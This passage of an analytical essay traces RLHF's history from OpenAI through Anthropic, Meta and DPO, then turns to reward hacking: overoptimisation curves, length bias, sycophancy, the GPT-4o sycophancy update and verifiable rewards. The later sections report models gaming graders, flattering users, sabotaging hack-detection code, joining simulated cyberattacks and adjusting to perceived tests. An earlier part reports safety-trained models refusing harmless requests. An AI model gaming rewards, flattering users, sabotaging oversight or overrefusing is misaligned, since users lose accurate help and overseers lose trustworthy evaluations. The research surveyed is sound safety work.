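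Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers collected judgements in large batches, trained the raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). On Reddit posts, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%.

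This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of human feedback. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers their scores by about five percentage points. The training data took raters thousands of hours to produce. The team couldn't afford to spend as much on well-written example summaries, so we don't know how well imitation would have done with better examples. Training the larger model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

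Christiano thought the method now looked ready for real products, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's own products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which grew into InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked with him on the 2017 paper, took over the team.

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | *Learning to summarize*, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
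|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two writing styles, two kinds of summary | Summaries of Reddit posts | Whatever customers asked for |
| Largest model trained on feedback | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Human judgements | 5,000 to 60,000 per task | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts |

OpenAI immediately released code for a small version of the 2019 system, but researchers wrote only a few dozen preprints a year about RLHF in 2021 and 2022. People seem to have mattered more than software in this period. Christiano worked on all of these papers, and each team started from its predecessor's mistakes. This fits Burt's account of brokers better than Fujimura's account of packages, although we would expect personal contact to matter most inside a single company.

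### The alignment tax

OpenAI's customers gave the InstructGPT team training prompts that university researchers didn't have. People rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models. OpenAI then let customers try these early versions and used their prompts to train later ones.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Academic collections contain many tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification and answering factual questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

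Contractors judging how well models handled customers' requests preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which had about 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In a blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, one researcher described the smaller model's result as "equal performance" and thought that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested. "Equal performance" overstates the result, because the contractors weren't judging how much the models knew. On a test of truthfulness, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

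Ouyang and colleagues call the drop in InstructGPT's reading and translation scores an "alignment tax", meaning the performance lost by aligning a model. They worried that companies wouldn't adopt a method with a high tax and would deploy more capable but less aligned models instead. Mixing pretraining text into the training removed most of the tax. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

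The argument for a low alignment tax is about safety, but product teams also want methods that are cheap and barely reduce performance. The alignment team had set out to make RLHF such a method, so a company didn't need to care about alignment to adopt it.

### Anthropic and Meta

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers, also co-wrote Anthropic's first papers on human feedback. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed using chat assistants to study alignment and wanted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues used these three criteria to evaluate InstructGPT. Askell had worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic, so ideas were still passing between the companies through former colleagues.

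In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two aims sometimes conflict. Their small models did much worse on standard tests after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better on some of them. Later that year they introduced constitutional AI, which uses AI judgements in place of some human ones. The model also criticises and rewrites its own answers, which replaces some of the human demonstrations. For alignment researchers, this was a step towards supervising systems that people can't easily check, and it also saved money for anyone paying raters.

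Meta's team had less direct contact with this history, so its experience is a better test of whether researchers could learn the method from published papers. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) write in *Llama 2* that many of them initially preferred to train on written examples. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. They changed their minds after collecting 27,540 examples, when they noticed that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. They then shifted more of their effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them, about 22 times as many as OpenAI had used for its summaries.

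Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and said how much better their choice was. Touvron and colleagues used these strengths of preference to modify the usual loss for the reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator had a clear preference, which pushes the two scores further apart. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because Anthropic had found that the two goals conflict. The safety model picked the same answer as the annotators 94% of the time when they had rated one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they were unsure or saw hardly any difference.

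For most of the project, the team had the model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. The team repeated this with fresh comparisons of answers from each new version, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the answers change. It added PPO only for the last version.

Meta's training also had an alignment tax. The third version of the chatbot was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme, and the team addressed this by adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data. Safety training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. This was rare for ordinary prompts (about 0.05%) but much more common for prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

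Meta clearly took several things from alignment research. Touvron and colleagues used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons to train their safety reward model, and they credit Askell's paper for a technique called context distillation. In this technique, the model answers a risky prompt after an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and then learns to give the same answer without the instruction. But Meta's team also had relevant experience, because Thomas Scialom, one of the two corresponding authors on Touvron's paper, had published related methods for training text generators in 2020.

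The purpose of human judgement changed. In the 2020 paper, OpenAI's researchers were especially interested in tasks where people can't easily tell whether an answer is good. Touvron and colleagues were impressed by how much people can judge. They pointed out that most of us can criticise a painting without being able to paint, and argued that comparisons therefore let a model write better than its annotators. Both views can be right, depending on the task. Still, the two teams drew different lessons from almost the same reward model, as Star and Griesemer would expect of a boundary object.

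### Doing without the reward model

The usual recipe was still cumbersome. With PPO, the 2020 team had to handle four networks: the model being trained, a fixed copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a network that estimates future reward. The model being trained also had to write new answers throughout the process.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the same objective can be reached with an ordinary loss on pairs of answers. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the goal of RLHF for a single prompt $x$:

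$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

As before, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. If we allow any policy at all, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

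The formula for the best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ so that good answers become more likely, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. We can use this formula to rewrite the goal as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$.

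This looks useless in practice because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. If answers are 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model knows 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ of them. But we can take logarithms and rearrange the formula to give the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

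The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose there are two answers, A and B, with rewards of 2 and 1. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the starting model choose A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by $e^2$ and $e^1$ gives about 1.48 and 2.17, so $Z$ is about 3.65 and the best policy chooses A 40.5% of the time and B 59.5%. Now suppose we know only the two policies. The log ratios are $\log(0.405/0.2)\approx 0.70$ for A and $\log(0.595/0.8)\approx -0.30$ for B. Each is 1.30 below the true reward, because $\log Z\approx 1.30$. The difference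 between them is still 1, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the same 73% chance that a person prefers A.

The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each answer then has a score that depends only on how likely the two models are to give it:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to fit people's choices by lowering this loss:

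$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the old loss for the reward model, with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\theta$. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### Why the shortcut spread

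DPO needs two networks instead of four, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training. A team that already knows how to fine-tune a language model can use it with few changes. Rafailov and colleagues also took all their human comparisons for training from public datasets that alignment teams at two companies had already collected, OpenAI's on summaries and Anthropic's on dialogues.

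"Direct Preference Optimization" reports that DPO worked well with almost no tuning. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In a simpler test, where the model wrote positive film reviews and a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO for the same amount of drift from the original model, even when PPO had access to that reward.

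These results show that DPO was good enough to use, but not that it is better than PPO in general. The largest models tested had about 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the only PPO model in the comparison came from a public source and did no better than a pretrained model without fine-tuning, so the team used a different method as a stand-in for good PPO. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Meta found it important to keep collecting new ones as its model changed. A large company might reasonably decide that PPO is worth the extra trouble, but without DPO a small laboratory would often have done no preference training at all.

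The formula for the best policy also came from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues had published it in 2019, without the constant, and used it to estimate how far PPO fell short of the best possible result. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to other work, including a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on controlling robots. According to their contribution notes, Archit Sharma started the discussion of using methods of this kind in place of PPO. A group that knew the robotics literature turned a formula that OpenAI's alignment team had used for measurement into a training method.

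DPO is the clearest case so far of a standardized package in Fujimura's sense, because other groups can adopt it without hiring anyone who has used it before. It may explain part of the steep rise in preprints about RLHF and related methods that began in 2023, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have attracted many researchers anyway.

### Who gets the credit?

If obliteration by incorporation was under way, papers that use human feedback should have stopped citing the method's sources. The table below shows whether two papers from OpenAI and two later ones from elsewhere cite those sources. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues are research agendas, and the 2017 paper introduced the method.

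| | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Leike and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Learning to summarize*, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | Not in its discussion of earlier work |

All four papers cite the 2017 paper, so it had not undergone obliteration by 2023. None of them cites *Concrete Problems*, but this isn't obliteration either. Dario Amodei was its lead author and also worked on both OpenAI papers, so his own team had never treated it as a source for the method.

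The last column shows that OpenAI's researchers cited Leike's agenda as part of their reason for doing the work, while the two later papers explain RLHF without citing it. We would expect roughly this pattern if the procedure spread faster than its original aims. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only two later papers, and a paper about an algorithm has little need to cite a research agenda.

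OpenAI's alignment team had stopped citing Bradley and Terry in its three papers on language models. Rafailov and colleagues, an academic group, restored the references to older mathematics that the team had left out, citing Bradley and Terry, Luce, and work on dueling bandits and preference-based reinforcement learning. Touvron and colleagues describe their loss as consistent with the InstructGPT paper and don't cite Bradley and Terry. They also write that the 2020 summarization paper "first showcased" RLHF, although Ziegler and colleagues had already used it for summaries. Merton described this kind of misplaced credit too.

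A proper test would take a random sample of training reports from each year up to 2026 and record whether each one uses RLHF and whom it cites. Four well-known papers can show that citations to sources had not disappeared by 2023, but they can't show what happened after RLHF was in textbooks.

### What companies stopped publishing

The InstructGPT paper gives the size of each dataset, the full training objective, the amount of computation used and the way OpenAI chose its contractors. A year later, OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had used RLHF, but withheld the model's size, data, computation and training method. It cited both competition and safety as reasons. Touvron and colleagues complained that companies' fine-tuning was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce, and that this held back the wider community's alignment research.

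*Llama 2* restored a good deal of the missing detail, describing how Meta collected its comparisons and mixed them with public data, and what went wrong between versions. Meta also released the models, though not its 1.4 million comparisons. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI went further with Tülu 3, publishing the data, code and recipe. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in 2025 and described how it had trained it, but did not release the training data. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, uses InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and R1 as the standard recipes in his textbook, and says one purpose of the book is to explain research that large companies often hide.

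This secrecy limits what we can conclude about adoption. DPO looks dominant partly because people who use it tend to publish, while a company that has improved PPO may not disclose it. The published record after 2022 is therefore a better guide to practice at universities and open projects than at the companies with the most capable models.

Human comparisons are used more narrowly in 2026 than when ChatGPT came out. Lambert places preference training, which includes RLHF and DPO, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It mostly improves style and other qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in capabilities. In early 2023 most people interested in this kind of training were interested in RLHF, which Lambert now calls "just one piece". Companies without the expertise can still pay others to do RLHF for them.

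## How did reward hacking become a problem for everyone who trains models?

Models trained on human comparisons learn to exploit them, a problem called reward hacking. This is one reason companies now use comparisons more narrowly. Alignment researchers described reward hacking before anyone had applied RLHF to a language model. By 2026 it was a standard topic in general work on training, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods, has a subsection on it.

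### From a cleaning robot to a definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it could get a perfect score by closing its eyes. The paper called this reward hacking, but the idea was older. Computer scientists already knew of an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio, picking up the signal of a nearby PC. Economists had Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

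Amodei and colleagues listed six causes of reward hacking, and two of them apply directly to human feedback. A learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to unusual inputs. A measure may also track success only until a system optimises for it, as when a robot judged by how much bleach it uses pours the bleach down the drain. One of their ten remedies was to train the reward function in advance and then keep it fixed so that the agent couldn't influence it, but they warned that nobody could then correct it. A reward model in RLHF has this weakness until someone retrains it.

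They also rejected the view that each case is just one designer's mistake. They argued that if the cases have general causes, machine-learning researchers can study those causes and perhaps remove them. But they conceded that developers of the simple systems of 2016 could often fix such problems as they went along.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ the proxy reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

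$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

Their example is also a cleaning robot, with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. The proxy is therefore hackable. If the robot earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, and always follows a fixed plan, no plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

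If the robot can act at random, the proxy and the true reward can rank two plans in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen nine days out of ten, and doing nothing on the tenth, earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, when every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

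Almost every reward in use is hackable by this definition, so engineers can't use it to tell which ones will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. It counts a reward as hackable if any improvement on the proxy could make things worse, regardless of how far the optimisation actually goes.

### How much optimisation is too much?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI. John Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so the team used a model instead of people. This "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between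 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. To measure how far the answers had moved, they used the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

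$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

At the start, $d$ is zero. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, so nobody has to estimate it. The gold score $R$, measured relative to the start, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise.

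Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$ (values chosen only for illustration):

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |

The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$. Sampling 22,000 answers instead of 147 takes 150 times as much work and yields the same true score, while the proxy score rises steadily. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, that is a distance of about 4.5 and a true score of about 1.8.

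Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than guessing. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial model without raising the true score, so its effect was much like stopping early. The team cautions that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

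The reinforcement learning formula also suggests why Meta found it important to keep collecting comparisons as its chatbot changed. If a team covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the predicted final true score rises by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very large $k$.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a muddled definition of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave that a higher score, 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

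Later researchers found similar curves for methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not prevent reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods. With GPT-4's comparisons as the true score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

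Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true score grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Engineers who let the model drift further than the data supports risk overoptimising.

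The point where hacking begins on such a curve depends on the definition of hacking. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy that correlates with the true reward for the starting policy's behaviour. They call it hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In the example above, the true score begins to fall at $d=2.5$ but stays above its starting level until $d=5$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and notes that it is less strict than Skalse's.

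### Longer answers and more agreeable ones

Reward models can easily pick up on length. If the longer answer is usually the better one in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better and keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that models in the InstructGPT setting wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

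*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's open recipe, compared DPO with and without a correction for length. Ordinary DPO averaged 55.2 across the tests, slightly below the 55.7 of the model it started from, and the best length-corrected version reached 57.3. The comparison is a little unfair because the paper lists six settings for the corrected version and one for ordinary DPO. The 2024 study of DPO-like methods found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

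Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to correct because the raters may like it too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when a user questioned their answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

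Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's comparison data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But each feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by at most about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

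The researchers tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts with the help of a similar reward model, while the plain corrections were short and written by people.

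Some kinds of sycophancy increased as reinforcement learning optimised Claude 2 against this reward model, but best-of-$n$ sampling with the same reward model reduced others. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) narrowed the explanation further by distinguishing warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claim. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was warranted.

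This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even a small average gap may matter a lot once a model is trained heavily on raters' preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

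OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

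OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

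Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, as it did with other safety risks. Sharma and colleagues had published their results 18 months earlier. It took a public failure to change how the company released models, since contact between researchers and the product team had not been enough.

Outsiders could easily read the episode as an engineering incident. OpenAI's first, shorter statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin". He compared the later, fuller account to a good outage post-mortem, except that the fault was an "AI personality bug".

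### Replacing the judge with a check

If the true score peaks and then falls, a team that trains against a learned reward has to stop early. To train longer, it needs a reward that is harder to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning for language models has moved to verifiable rewards, which "sustain much longer optimization".

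The Tülu 3 team named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could check.

Accuracy improved on all three of the tests the team had targeted. Adding the reward model's score to the check gave worse results than the check alone, but training worked best when PPO's network for estimating future reward started as a copy of a reward model. Overoptimisation still occurred. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the model drifted further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell.

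Lambert describes this stage as a precursor to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models for large-scale training on reasoning because they are prone to reward hacking and expensive to retrain. It used simple rules to check answers and their format, and kept reward models for general requests that no rule could judge. DeepSeek was trying to improve reasoning, and it chose its method partly to avoid a problem that safety researchers had named.

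A check can also be wrong. Unit tests cover only part of what a program should do, and the grading code may have bugs. *Concrete Problems* opens its discussion of reward hacking with a bug of this kind. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit a weakness in its grader. In up to 49.8% of its responses, it exploited the weakness while giving an incorrect solution.

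There is some evidence that errors in the reward matter less than this suggests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents training as robust to erroneous rewards, in a setting where a language model grades answers against a rubric. But the study does not try to establish which errors cause which outcomes. That is probably the key question, because random errors mostly add noise, whereas a model can learn to trigger a consistent error every time.

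Many tasks have no correct answer to check against. Baldo and colleagues trained models for counselling and creative writing using only a reward model's score. The score kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually declined. To fix this, they had a language model read the answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Without the penalties, these habits spread to most answers and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

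### Does a model that learns to cheat learn anything else?

The most direct evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such hacks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things nobody had rewarded, including reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with fictional attackers. In about 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to help detect reward hacking.

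Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the hacks avoided this wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting also avoided most of it, although the model still learned to hack. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from ordinary text that people who cheat are untrustworthy in other ways too, and that permission to hack broke this association.

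The experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and picked tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The general survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* nevertheless describes this kind of spread, including sabotage, in its subsection on reward hacking.

Evidence from 2026 is closer to real use. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It added new tests, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. It also said reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

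In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained a model to hack its rewards and put it in simulations of recent unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems. The model took part in the attack in every simulation, while a version without that training never did. Standard behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong. The researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents, though a simulation can't establish that it caused them.

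Training on faulty rewards may not be the only source of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small test worlds in which an agent can see one objective but not a second one, about safety. Leading models scored well on the visible objective and poorly on the hidden one without any training on the task, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper describes such failures as a structural consequence of capable models optimising proxies. Some of the models' apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task, so it isn't always clear that a high score with a bad outcome involves anything like cheating.

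Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper on human preferences, made reward hacking part of a much larger argument in the Hinton Lectures, a public series held in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In the third lecture, covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano added that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

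The experiments support the claim that models learn to satisfy a grader, but they can't establish a three-year forecast, which also depends on how quickly capabilities grow and how companies respond. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published days after the lectures, Christiano expects fixes for reward hacks and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

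### A fault to patch, or evidence about training?

Engineers and alignment researchers share a loose idea of reward hacking, in which a system scores well and fails at the real task. Their working definitions differ:

| Source | What counts as hacking or overoptimisation |
|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Some change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward |
| *Correlated Proxies* | Maximising the proxy leaves the true reward below its starting level |
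| Gao and colleagues | Further optimisation lowers the true score |
| *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | A response exploits the check and gives a wrong solution |

*HARVE* (2026) treats hacking as a fault in the reward model. It introduces 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers covering 13 patterns and finds severe failures in eight reward models. Without retraining, it edits the part of each model that produces the score so that it responds less to hacked features. For an engineer who shares this view of hacking, that may be enough. Someone who sees hacking as evidence about what training teaches would also ask what a language model had already learned from the faulty scores.

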